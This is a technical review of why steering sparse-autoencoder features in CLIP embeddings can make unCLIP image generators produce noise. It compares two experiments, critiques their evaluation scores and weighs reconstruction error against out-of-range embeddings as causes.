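Discarded features steered worse than retained ones. Kulkarni and colleagues expected this because they had used the steerability score to decide which features to discard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where four of the six researchers work, also reports more success with retained features and higher failure rates with discarded ones. Neither account gives the rates, and Kulkarni and colleagues note some failures and partial successes in every group.

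The grids show only 16 examples from 65,536 features, so they illustrate the outcomes without showing how common each one is. Kulkarni and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the examples.

Some of the labels make success hard to judge. A fish is fairly easy to recognize in a picture, but many textures could count as "made of pores", and even a grainy picture might pass for a success. The labels are also unreliable. This SAE's average interpretability score was 0.058, compared with 0.154 for the SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues attached to LLaVA. A steered picture can therefore fail to match the feature's label and still show what the feature responds to.

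Partial success is easier to recognise in the matching grids for LLaVA, which had to describe the steered input in one word. The "bread" feature produced "bread", and "chocolate syrup" produced the related word "cookie", but "race" produced "truth". LLaVA's mistakes are still ordinary words, so these grids show that steering can miss the intended concept even when the output is clean, but they can't show what makes a picture noisy.

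### What a score of 0.64 means

One way to score a steered picture would be to have CLIP compare it with the name of the concept. Kulkarni and colleagues decided against this because such scores expect clean images, and some of their pictures were partly or completely noisy. They compared pictures with pictures instead:

1. Find the 16 images that activate the feature most.
2. Steer the generator with the feature to make a new picture.
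3. Encode all 17 with DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from images without captions.
4. Average the similarity between the new picture and each of the 16 images.

This also avoids using CLIP to judge an edit made inside CLIP. The plain SAE's scores, averaged over all features, were 0.642 with unit-vector steering and 0.654 with white-image steering, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with concept supervision scored slightly higher with both methods.

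Each average covers 65,536 features, so even the small gap between the two forms of steering is unlikely to be due to chance. The white image may have prevented noise, but slightly better content or plainer backgrounds could also explain the gap.

The same plain SAE method scored only about 0.2 on LLaVA, but as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, that score compares texts, so the scales are different. The score of a failed edit would be a more useful comparison. For LLaVA, they offer CLIP's own neurons, without an SAE, as a rough reference point. These had an average steerability score of 0.173, only a little below the SAE's 0.203 with white-image steering. They give no such baseline for the unCLIP generator.

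The baseline could be high, depending on how Kulkarni and colleagues converted cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, to a 0-to-1 scale. They don't give their formula, but a common one adds 1 and halves the result. With that formula, two pictures with a cosine similarity of zero would score 0.5, and a score of 0.642 would correspond to a cosine similarity of only 0.28.

Very different sets of pictures can also have the same average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good steered picture scores 0.80 and a noisy one 0.40. An SAE that gives 60% good pictures and 40% noisy ones would average 0.64. An SAE that never gives noisy pictures, but whose pictures are all only loosely related to their features, could also average 0.64. Someone editing images would want to know which of these SAEs they were using.

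In the published results, about 55% of the features scored above the mean, so those below it must be further from it, on average, than those above. A minority of very bad pictures would produce this pattern, although other distributions would too.

Even a single picture's score depends on both how clean the picture is and whether it shows the right content, so a grainy picture of a speedometer might well score higher than a clean picture of something else. DINOv2 outputs a vector for pure noise as it does for a photograph, and Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how similar that vector is to those of real images.

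### Is noise rare or common?

Kulkarni and colleagues contradict themselves about how often the images come out noisy. In the method section they write that the generator "may rarely return partially or completely noisy images", but in the results they write that SAE features "often produce noisy images". Both statements also appear in the version presented at CVPR 2026, and neither comes with a count.

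They may have meant that noise was rare across all their pictures, including those from concept-supervised features, but common among those from the plain SAE. In their appendix, they write more mildly about white-image steering that SAE features "tend to produce more noisy images", which could be true even if noisy pictures were uncommon in both groups.

In a shorter workshop paper, Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the noisy images mostly to discarded features, writing that concept-supervised and retained features "consistently produce coherent outputs, while discarded neurons fail". This is hard to reconcile with the conference paper, which mentions failures for all groups. It also doesn't justify the word "rarely", because discarded features make up more than half of the plain SAE, and noise would be common if most of them gave noisy pictures.

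We can conclude that noise was frequent enough to influence the choice of score, and that the researchers could see a difference between the groups. The true rate for the plain SAE could be 2% or 40%. Someone could measure it by looking at images from a few hundred random features, much as Daujotas's reviewer did with the icons.

### Ways an edit can fail

Between them, the two experiments include several different failures:

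- All or part of the picture is noise. Kulkarni and colleagues report both for steering at strength 50.
- The picture is coherent but less attractive. Daujotas saw this when he used the SAE's reconstruction without the residual.
- The picture hardly changes. This happened with some of Daujotas's icons, typically for text or compression artifacts.
- The concept appears only in part. These are the yellow pictures in Kulkarni and colleagues' grids.
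- The concept doesn't appear. Kulkarni and colleagues mark failures in red, whether the picture is noisy or a clean image of something else.
- The picture breaks down as the user pushes features harder. The evidence for this is the reader's comment about Daujotas's playground.

An image can be noisy and still show the right concept, so a good test would measure noise and content separately. Neither experiment did this. Daujotas's reviewer checked the icons for the intended change, and the DINOv2 score combines noise and content.

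### How the two set-ups differ

Daujotas's pictures may have been cleaner because he kept the residual, or because he started from real embeddings, which gave the generator a description of a complete scene. Unit-vector steering removes both the residual and that description, so comparing the two experiments can't separate their effects. Daujotas did see quality drop without the residual, but he described a loss of aesthetic quality rather than noise, and the generator still received a description of a complete scene.

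The strengths are also difficult to compare. Daujotas scaled his icons to activations that occurred in real embeddings, while Kulkarni and colleagues used 50 for every feature and don't report the features' normal range. A value of 50 would be 25 times the maximum for a feature that normally peaks at 2, but only 2.5 times for one that peaks at 20, which is gentler than Daujotas's 7.5. Either experiment may therefore have used stronger edits than the other.

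The tests also used different features. Daujotas's icons came from a library of about 50,000 features that excluded most of the dead ones. Kulkarni and colleagues averaged over their entire dictionary, including features they later discarded. The success rates could differ because one test included more weak features, even if the generators were the same.

Any of the differences below could explain why one experiment gave mostly coherent pictures and the other gave noisy ones. Changing one at a time would help identify the cause. Unit-vector steering with Daujotas's SAE and Kandinsky 2.2 would show whether the starting embedding matters. Adding one of Kulkarni and colleagues' features to a real photograph's activation, with the residual intact, would test this on Stable Diffusion.

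| | Daujotas | Kulkarni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Embedding of a real photo or a template picture | No picture, or the code of a white image |
| Residual | Added back | Not added back |
| Strength | 7.5 times the maximum activation for icons; set by the user in the playground | 50 for every feature |
| CLIP encoder | ViT-bigG/14 | ViT-L |
| Place of the edit | Finished image embedding, 1,280 numbers | Apparently inside the encoder, 1,024 numbers |
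| Decoder | Kandinsky 2.2, no text prompt | unCLIP version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which also takes a text prompt |
| SAE | 163,840 features, about 58,000 alive | 65,536 features, Matryoshka with batch top-k |
| Features tested | 200 random icons, plus free use of the playground | Whole dictionary for the scores, 16 plain-SAE examples in the grids |
| Way of judging | A person checking whether the icon shows the change | DINOv2 similarity, plus colour-coded grids |
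| Reported result | 88% of icons clear; edited pictures coherent | Average score of 0.642 or 0.654; noise "rarely" or "often" |

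## Explanation one: the autoencoder loses information the generator needs

Daujotas restored the reconstruction residual after each edit, and Kulkarni and colleagues left it out. Writing $r$ for the residual, plain decoding gives the generator

$$v' = v + \Delta\, d_j - r$$

The first explanation is that the generator needs information in the residual $r$, which the SAE fails to reconstruct. Losing that information makes the image worse, however sensible the edit is. If this is right, passing an activation through the SAE without editing it should also make images worse, and adding the residual back should restore them.

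### How a small error can do large damage

SAE training minimises $\|r\|^2$, which penalises an error of a given length equally in every direction. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an SAE with few features available reduces the loss most by reconstructing the high-variance directions. Ignoring a low-variance direction barely increases the loss.

The generator may depend on different directions from the ones the autoencoder preserves. A small error $r$ changes the picture by roughly $Jr$, where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly the picture responds to each entry of the activation. Ranking errors by $\|r\|^2$ or by $\|Jr\|^2$ gives the same order only if the picture responds equally to every direction.

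In an invented example, an activation has two entries. The first has a variance of 99 and changes the picture by 0.1 per unit. The second has a variance of 1 and changes the picture by 10 per unit. An SAE that reproduces the first entry perfectly and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance in the activations. But it loses about 99% of the variance in the pictures, because the first entry contributes $99 \times 0.1^2 \approx 1$ to that variance and the second contributes $1 \times 10^2 = 100$.

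Real residuals aren't tiny either. Daujotas reported 88% explained variance, which is based on squared lengths, so a typical residual is about $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$ times as long as an embedding's typical distance from the average. Guidance then amplifies the effect of this error, as it does for any change in the embedding.

Nobody seems to have measured $J$ for an unCLIP generator in this way, but there is evidence from a language model that squared error can be a poor measure of damage. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) included SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Their reconstructions changed the output little despite high squared error.

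### What goes missing

Kulkarni and colleagues measured how much each feature contributes to reconstruction. They set one feature at a time to zero, recorded how much the reconstruction loss rose, and averaged the increases within four groups of features. They did this for the SAE attached to LLaVA, not the one for the unCLIP generator.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 0.000016 | 0.000011 |
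| High interpretability | 0.0000014 | 0.0000039 |

Among features with low steerability, those with low interpretability mattered about 11 times as much as interpretable ones, and among highly steerable features they mattered about 3 times as much. The features people would most like to steer, which scored high on both measures, made up 19% of the dictionary. Multiplying each group's average by its size gives them about 8% of the total increase, though this figure is rough because the contributions of overlapping features don't simply add up.

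So most of the reconstruction depends on features nobody would pick for an edit, and explained variance is a poor guide to the features people would pick. But zeroing a feature removes something the SAE had reproduced, so we can't learn from this measurement what is in the residual.

In one case in the same appendix, steering improved even though reconstruction got worse. After Kulkarni and colleagues pruned the LLaVA SAE by steerability alone and added concept-supervised features, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy with the reconstructed activations fell from 74.07% to 70.99%, while the average score for white-image steering rose from 0.203 to 0.269. The rise is unsurprising because they had selected features for steerability, but the poorer reconstruction didn't prevent it. In another test, allowing more than 30 concept-supervised features to be active improved reconstruction but lowered steerability.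 They suggest that the steered concept then has to compete with too many others.

The most detailed work on the residual itself is on language models. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the residual from the original activation, which should fail if the residual is random. Multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residual, depending on the SAE, and a similar formula predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. SAEs seem to consistently fail to learn some directions.

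A bigger dictionary may not help with all of this. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed about the same size when the dictionary grew and the number of active features stayed fixed. Both this part and the linearly predictable part raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

If SAEs for CLIP behave similarly, the generator is missing similar kinds of information every time. That could make every picture a little duller, as Daujotas saw when he decoded without the residual. It is less obvious why this loss would make only some pictures grainy.

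Engels and colleagues recount a dispute over whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. Wes Gurnee found that putting a reconstruction into a language model hurt its predictions more than a random change of the same length. In follow-up studies, the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, errors from ordinary SAEs likewise had close to the same effect as a matched random baseline. Generator experiments need such a baseline too, because any disturbance to the embedding may make the picture worse.

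A later theory paper, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), offers a reason for some of the gaps. According to its theory, a pattern can remain in the residual if it varies widely while each of the SAE's features is off, because training then doesn't push any feature to capture it. The paper also ran computer code through an SAE trained on web text, and the clearest gaps involved whitespace, which carries structure in code. By analogy, an SAE trained on ImageNet photographs might lose more from a diagram or a watercolour than from a photograph.

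A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good directions for steering. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Batch top-k and Matryoshka SAEs, the two designs that Kulkarni and colleagues combined, each explained about 67% of the variance, but the batch top-k SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

### Classifying pictures with and without the residual

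The clearest test on CLIP embeddings comes from classification. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, introduced Visual Sparse Steering, which changes a picture's embedding before CLIP compares it with the names of the possible classes. The method multiplies all of the picture's active features by $\gamma$, scales the resulting change by $\lambda$, adds it to the original embedding and restores the embedding's original length. With $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the embedding before that last step is

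$$v' = v + \alpha(\hat v - b) = v + \alpha(v - b) - \alpha r$$

The term $\alpha(v-b)$ stretches the embedding away from the SAE's offset, which lies close to the average embedding. This exaggerates whatever is distinctive about the picture. The term $\alpha r$ is reconstruction error that enters through the edit, and its length is

$$\|\alpha r\| = \alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}\;\|v-\bar v\|$$

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared length of this picture's residual divided by the squared distance of its embedding from the average. The result, which Chatzoudis and colleagues present as a guarantee of faithfulness, follows directly from this definition. It gives the exact size of the error but doesn't show how much the error would affect a classifier or a generator.

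They compared the method with plain decoding on three collections of pictures. These are the percentages that the smaller of their two CLIP encoders classified correctly:

| Embedding used | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 (birds) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.07 | 51.76 | 56.64 |
| Reconstruction, no edit | 58.22 | 48.08 | 36.33 |
| Reconstruction with features amplified | 62.69 | 49.41 | 39.49 |
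| Original plus the scaled change | 64.52 | 52.69 | 58.14 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, replacing the embedding with its reconstruction lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, even without any edits. Amplifying the features recovered only about 3 of those points, while adding the change to the original embedding gave higher accuracy than unedited CLIP. The last two rows differ in more than the residual, because Visual Sparse Steering also has an extra strength setting and restores the embedding's length. Still, a gap of almost 19 points on one dataset is strong evidence that this SAE had lost information the classifier used.

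The gains over unedited CLIP are weaker evidence for steering with features, because by the equation above, a perfect SAE would leave only the stretch away from $b$, which doesn't take an SAE to compute.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained one SAE on all three collections. Steering with it helped on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where FVU was about 0.21 and 0.44. On the bird photographs, FVU was about 1.93, so the reconstruction was worse than using the average embedding, and steering lowered accuracy by 2.95 points.

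Their remedy for bad reconstructions is a gate that leaves the embedding unedited whenever a picture's FVU exceeds a threshold. On aircraft photographs, which the SAE had not trained on, ungated steering cut accuracy from 24.87% to 18.57%. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of FVU in the calibration pictures, the gate restored accuracy to 24.87% by leaving essentially every picture's embedding unedited. On satellite images the gate still allowed 63% of the edits, and accuracy was slightly below unedited CLIP's.

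The loss was smaller in an unrelated system. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) placed an SAE inside PatchCore, a program that detects defects in images. Without any edit, dropping the residual lowered the average AUROC (roughly, the chance that the detector ranks a defective example above a normal one) from 0.8724 to 0.8368.

### The same comparison inside image generators

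A classifier only has to pick the right label, so the losses measured in one may not carry over to a generator. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind OrthoEraser, studied whether steering could bring back concepts removed from a diffusion model. In a side experiment, they retrained one of their SAEs for different lengths of time and applied the same kind of edit with and without the residual. They used a detector to measure how often the intended object, a cat, appeared.

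| Explained variance of the retrained SAE | Cat found, residual dropped | Cat found, residual kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 36% | 77% |
| 0.58 | 59% | 84% |
| 0.66 | 84% | 88% |
| 0.74 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.78 | 70% | 89% |

The quality of the SAE measurably affected success only when the residual was dropped, as the explanation predicts. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation in an image generator. But plain decoding did better than the residual version at an explained variance of 0.74, then got worse again at 0.78, so the relationship is far from smooth. The experiment also covers only one concept, and the detector tested for a cat rather than for noise.

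*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* used a vision-language model to count noise and other artifacts in pictures from four SAE methods for erasing objects, and the results fit this explanation poorly. SAeUron and SAEmnesia pass on the decoded activation without the residual, and 57% and 49.8% of their pictures had artifacts. The other two methods add a multiple of a decoder direction to the original activation, so they lose nothing in reconstruction, yet 43.1% and 61% of their pictures had artifacts. Without steering, the rate was 1% or 2%.

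The results aren't directly comparable because the methods used different SAEs and strengths, and the one with 61% ran on SDXL Turbo instead of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Keeping the residual may well have helped a little, but about half the pictures still had artifacts.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes an edit that blends activations with their reconstructions, and calls it "typically stabilizing" because blending shrinks the distance to the reconstruction. Blending does this by construction, but whether it improves the image depends on whether the generator needed the information in the residual, which is still in question.

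Keeping the residual takes almost no extra effort, and recent work does it routinely. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edit features of image encoders and turn the edited activations back into pictures. They add only the selected feature's change to the original activations, reasoning that reconstruction errors in every dimension would otherwise mix with the intended edit.

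### Building sparsity into CLIP

Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to train CLIP itself to output sparse embeddings, as Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did in *Sparse CLIP*. They widened its final layer by a factor of 72, to 55,296 numbers, set negative values to zero, and otherwise trained it to match images with captions as usual. Fewer than 1% of the numbers are active for a typical picture. Each number serves as a feature, so no decoder is needed to reconstruct the embedding.

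The sparser embeddings lost little performance. The better of the two main models averaged 75.6% on six classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, though it was worse at finding the right image for a caption. For a published SAE on another CLIP model, classifying from reconstructions lowered accuracy by about 1 to 2 points.

Qin and colleagues also measured Daujotas's SAE and found more than 10,000 active features per picture, though that count may include very weak activations. His embeddings have only 1,280 numbers each, so the SAE isn't compressing them much, yet it still misses 12% of the variance. Limiting it to a few dozen features would probably leave a larger residual.

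They tested steering on a vision-language model they had trained to read the sparse embeddings, not on an image generator. For each picture, they zeroed the features for the correct label and raised those for another label. Setting one or two features to 2.0 moved the answers towards the new label. Changing more features at high strengths produced far more abnormally long answers, which they treat as a sign of corruption. No reconstruction took place, so reconstruction error cannot have caused the corruption.

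Existing unCLIP generators expect ordinary CLIP embeddings, so someone would have to train a new generator to try this with images. In that setup, editing a feature would mean changing a single number, and any remaining noise could not come from an SAE's reconstruction error.

### Noise without a source picture

This explanation is harder to apply to unit-vector steering, which has no source picture whose details the SAE could lose. Even an SAE with perfect reconstruction would give the generator a vector that lacks almost everything that describes a normal scene. The SAE's loss of information therefore can't be the whole cause of the noise Kulkarni and colleagues saw with this method, and it may not contribute at all.

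*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found a similar split in a language model. It compared real activations with their SAE reconstructions and with artificial activations assembled from SAE features. GPT-2 responded almost identically to changes towards real activations and towards their reconstructions. The artificial activations had different effects mainly because of which features the researchers had combined, not because of reconstruction error.

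White-image steering does have a source picture, so the explanation is easy to test there. Instead of decoding the white image's code, a researcher would start from its original activation:

$$v' = v^{\text{white}} + (\alpha - z^{\text{white}}_j)\, d_j$$

If the pictures at strength 50 are as noisy as before, the missing residual wasn't the cause.

For edits to photographs, the experiment needs the same SAE, unCLIP generator, photographs, features and random starting points throughout. The researcher would make three versions of each photograph's embedding: one with the residual, one without it, and one with a random disturbance that has the same length as the residual and matches the statistics of real embeddings. The researcher would then add the same $\Delta d_j$ to all three, increasing $\Delta$ from 0, and people would rate the images separately for noise and for the intended concept.

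If lost information causes the noise, pictures without the residual should be noisy even at $\Delta = 0$, and noisier than those with the random disturbance. Pictures with the residual should stay clean as $\Delta$ grows. If all three versions start clean and break down at about the same strength, the edit is causing the noise. Repeating the test with SAEs of different quality, as Shi, Wei and colleagues did for the cat, would show how good a reconstruction has to be for leaving out the residual to make no difference.

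## Explanation two: the edit leaves the range the generator was trained on

An edit can give the generator a vector unlike anything in its training data, even if the reconstruction loses nothing. An unCLIP decoder is trained on the embeddings of real pictures. If no real picture has an embedding five times the usual length, or one that points almost entirely along a single sparse feature's direction, the decoder hasn't been trained on such vectors, and its noise estimates for them may be inaccurate.

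The generator is trained on real embeddings and also on blank ones, which are used for guidance. The unCLIP version of Stable Diffusion also accepts noisy embeddings, but its noise level is zero by default, so the decoder treats a steered embedding as a clean one.

An embedding outside the training range could make the picture noisy in at least two ways. Ramesh and colleagues' decoder adds a projection of the embedding to the code for the step number. An embedding five times too long contributes about five times as much to that sum, and could outweigh the code the network uses to estimate how much noise remains. Guidance could then amplify the error at every step. Both effects follow from the design, but published work does not appear to have measured either one in a steered unCLIP generator.

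### Where real embeddings lie

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) studied the embeddings of 5,000 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. They used the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32, which produces embeddings of 512 numbers, and kept the embeddings at their original lengths. The mean distance from the average embedding was 7.59, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, and no photograph was close to the average. The embeddings therefore form a thin shell, which is an ellipsoid rather than a sphere because they vary more in some directions than in others. Captions form a separate shell.

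The image shell is also off-centre. The average embedding $\bar v$ is 0.94 times as far from the origin as the shell is from $\bar v$, or about 7.1 units. A picture's deviation from the average is nearly perpendicular to $\bar v$, so a typical embedding has length

$$L \approx \sqrt{7.1^2 + 7.6^2} \approx 10.4$$

Every real embedding therefore shares a large component with every other, so the embeddings of two unrelated pictures still point in fairly similar directions. In *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025) used a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, and found that cosine similarities between pairs of pictures centred around 0.5.

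The lengths of CLIP image embeddings vary little from picture to picture. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4% of the average length for ViT-L/14 and 5.3% for ViT-B/32. CLIP's training doesn't set these lengths, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on them. When Ahnouch and Elaachak multiplied every embedding in a batch by a different random factor, the training loss stayed the same to every printed digit. But an unCLIP decoder receives the embeddings with their lengths intact. Its training data contains only a narrow range of lengths, so it is never trained on a vector several times too long.

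Moderate edits change an embedding's direction more than its length. Suppose an embedding has average length $L$, and an edit adds a perpendicular decoder direction scaled to length $0.3L$. The new length is $L\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.04L$, only about one standard deviation above average for ViT-L/14, but the embedding has turned by 17 degrees. Length becomes a serious problem only when the edit is at least about as large as the embedding.

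### How large is a strength of 50?

If the decoder direction has length 1, as SAE training often requires, a strength of 50 adds a vector of length 50, nearly five times the length of a typical ViT-B/32 embedding. The edited vector would then be between six and seven times as far from the average embedding as a real picture's embedding is.

Kulkarni and colleagues used a ViT-L encoder, for which these papers give the spread of lengths but no average, so the comparison has to stay in symbols. The relative size of the edit is

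$$\frac{\alpha\,\|d_j\|}{L}$$

where $\alpha$ is 50 and $L$ is the typical length of an activation at the layer where they made the edit. That layer was apparently inside the encoder, where activations may be much longer or shorter than the final embedding.

An edit made inside the encoder can only lengthen the final embedding so much, however strong the edit is, because CLIP's vision transformer normalises its last internal vector before projecting it into the embedding space. If Kulkarni and colleagues did edit an inner layer, the decoder may have received an embedding of fairly ordinary length that pointed in an unusual direction.

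At strength 50, the average component that real embeddings share is also only a small part of the steered vector. In unit-vector steering, that component can come only from the SAE's offset $b$ or from the feature's own direction. If $b$ equals the average embedding and $d_j$ is perpendicular to it, the ViT-B/32 figures give a cosine similarity of about 0.14 between the steered vector and the average, compared with 0.69 for a typical picture. At a strength of 7.6, the vector would match a typical picture's embedding in both length and distance from the average. It could still be unlike any real picture's embedding, because those reach that distance by combining many directions.

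### Measuring how unusual an embedding is

Plain distance treats all directions alike, but a step that is ordinary in one direction can be extreme in another. Whitening corrects for this. It subtracts the average embedding and rescales the result so that every direction has variance 1:

$$y = W(v - \bar v), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The edit $\Delta\,d_j$ moves the whitened embedding by

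$$\Delta\sqrt{d_j^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_j}$$

If real embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 along $d_j$, a step of length 1 moves the embedding by half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same step moves it by 20 standard deviations. Editing two features at the same strength can therefore push the embedding outside the normal range by very different amounts, even if their decoder directions have the same length.

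Betser and colleagues went further and used whitened length to estimate how likely an embedding is. In their tests, 98.3% of the whitened image coordinates looked normally distributed. If all the coordinates were independent and normal, the log-likelihood would be

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\left(d\log 2\pi + \|y\|^2\right)$$

with $d$ the number of coordinates, so longer whitened vectors would be less likely. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026) offers theoretical support for the normal distribution, arguing that this kind of training makes embeddings nearly Gaussian.

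Ahnouch and Elaachak dispute the inference from single coordinates to whole vectors. They reproduced the test on their own embeddings of MS-COCO pictures, and 98.7% of the coordinates passed when they split the pictures into groups of 250, as Betser and colleagues had. With all 5,000 pictures in one group, only 26.4% passed. The vectors' lengths also varied far too much, with a standard deviation of 3.92, against about 0.65 for Gaussian data put through the same procedure.

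Their explanation is that whitening magnifies the directions in which embeddings vary least. For ViT-L/14, the 95 directions with the most variance account for 66% of the squared distance from the average before whitening and 12% afterwards. Whitened length therefore mostly reflects the other 673 directions. Unusual pictures tend to have larger values in many of these directions at once, so whitened length measures how atypical a picture is.

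The measure still ranks embeddings well. Its rank correlation with the distance to a picture's nearest neighbours averaged 0.80 across the encoders tested. But a cut-off that should flag 1% of real pictures under the Gaussian formula flagged 31%. To detect edits that have gone too far, it is better to set the cut-off from real embeddings.

This explanation overlaps with the loss of information in reconstruction, because the low-variance directions that SAEs tend to miss make up most of an embedding's whitened length. A reconstruction that omits them can have a whitened length well below that of any real picture, so decoding without the residual may by itself take the embedding out of range.

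### Pictures from embeddings that no photograph has

The most direct evidence comes from Betser and colleagues' experiments with "opposite" embeddings. They moved each MS-COCO picture's embedding halfway around a circle, once in the original CLIP space and once in the whitened space, and used an unCLIP generator to turn each result into an image.

In the original space, the opposite of $v$ is $-v$. In the whitened space it is $-y$, which converts back to $2\bar v - v$. Writing $u = v - \bar v$ for what is distinctive about the picture, the two opposites are

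$$-v = -\bar v - u, \qquad 2\bar v - v = \bar v - u$$

Both reverse $u$, and both have about the length of a real embedding, because $u$ is nearly perpendicular to $\bar v$. They differ only in the sign of the average component. The pictures were very different:

| Pictures | Total variation | Entropy | Extreme pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 222.3 | 7.3 | 4.2% |
| Drawn from $-v$ | 156.7 | 4.8 | 55.5% |
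| Drawn from $2\bar v - v$ | 215.9 | 7.2 | 6.4% |

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and entropy measures how varied the pixel values are. The whitened opposites looked natural and showed recognisable scenes. The others were noise in blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, and in the enlarged example every colour channel was either fully off or fully on. This could happen if a generator overshot the range of valid colours, though Betser and colleagues didn't test this.

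So an embedding of normal length can produce noise if it points the wrong way, even if it isn't completely reversed. In the two examples Betser and colleagues show, moving around the circle in the original space gave noise at most angles outside the arc between the two source pictures. These changes are extreme compared with a modest edit to a photograph, but unit-vector steering at high strength also removes most of the average component.

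In another experiment, they encoded a photograph, drew a new picture from the embedding, encoded that picture, and repeated the loop. The pictures soon turned into noise. When they reset the whitened length to $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ on every pass, the content drifted but the pictures stayed reasonable. In terms of the original embedding, the reset is

$$v \;\to\; \bar v + c\,(v - \bar v), \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{768}}{\|y\|}$$

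which moves an unusual embedding back towards the average. Ahnouch and Elaachak's criticism leaves this result standing, since the average squared whitened length is 768 whatever the distribution. But real pictures vary widely around that value, so the reset also makes legitimately unusual pictures more ordinary. The loop accumulates errors from both the encoder and the decoder, and it doesn't show that one slightly unusual embedding would produce noise.

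Some unusual embeddings may instead produce noisy pictures because they are close to the embeddings of noisy pictures. Betser and colleagues also found that adding impulse noise to photographs increased the whitened length of their embeddings, and that more noise increased it further. To check this explanation, a researcher could encode the noisy output and compare the result with the embedding the decoder received. A close match would mean that the decoder had worked properly and that the edit had moved the embedding towards those of noisy pictures.

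### Rescaling embeddings before decoding

The evidence about length alone comes from privacy research. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) tried to recover a classifier's training pictures from its weights. One set of classifiers took CLIP embeddings as input, so the method recovered embeddings, which Karlo, an open unCLIP generator, turned into pictures.

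The method recovers directions better than lengths. Before decoding, Oz and colleagues therefore rescaled each recovered embedding $\hat x$ to the length of the training embedding $x$ it most resembled:

$$\hat x \;\to\; \frac{\|x\|}{\|\hat x\|}\,\hat x$$

The paper says that embeddings for the unCLIP decoder "should have the right scale". It corrects their length using the original training pictures, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and describes this as an unresolved problem. The researchers presumably wouldn't have accepted that weakness if the decoder had worked without the correction. However, they show no unCLIP pictures made from embeddings of the wrong length, so we can't tell from the paper whether the result would be noise, dull colours or something else.

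They do show that the wrong length can cause trouble for another method. For DINO, an image encoder without a matching decoder, they searched for a picture whose embedding matched a target. Multiplying the target by 1/10, 1/2, 2 or 10 sometimes made the resulting picture hard to recognise. The search tries to match each number in the target, and a target of the wrong length may have no matching picture. An unCLIP decoder could respond quite differently to an embedding of the wrong length.

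With the length corrected, the unCLIP pictures looked natural even when the recovered embedding matched the original poorly, and they often still showed something of the same class. So an inaccurate direction doesn't always cause noise. It may do so only when it is unlike the direction of any picture, as with Betser and colleagues' opposites.

### Strength and quality inside denoising networks

Two studies of Stable Diffusion models show the effects of making edits stronger or more numerous. Both edit activations inside the denoising network rather than CLIP embeddings, so their results apply here only by analogy.

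Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, steered choices that a prompt leaves open, such as which president appears in "a photo of the USA president". They used no SAE. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell the possible outcomes apart and added a multiple of the classifier's direction to the activations. In a test on SDXL, they pushed 100 pictures towards Barack Obama and used CLIP to measure how similar the results were to the originals:

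| Self-attention layers steered | Pictures changed to Obama | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers with the most accurate classifiers | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random layers | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 layers | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering all the layers changed eight more pictures than steering the best 20, but similarity fell by 0.114 on average. Some of that fall may reflect a more complete change of face, but the sample pictures also show damage. At high strengths, steering all layers or badly chosen ones severely degraded the image, while the best 20 tolerated a wider range of strengths.

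This fits the idea that many edits together push the network out of its normal range, but the number of edits isn't the only factor. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering the three layers with the least accurate classifiers caused severe artifacts, while steering the three with the most accurate classifiers preserved quality. The same steering strength may be relatively larger in some layers, or some directions may do more harm.

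Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, set the strength for each SAE feature relative to its largest activation in the training data:

$$\text{steering strength} = \gamma \max_x f_j(x)$$

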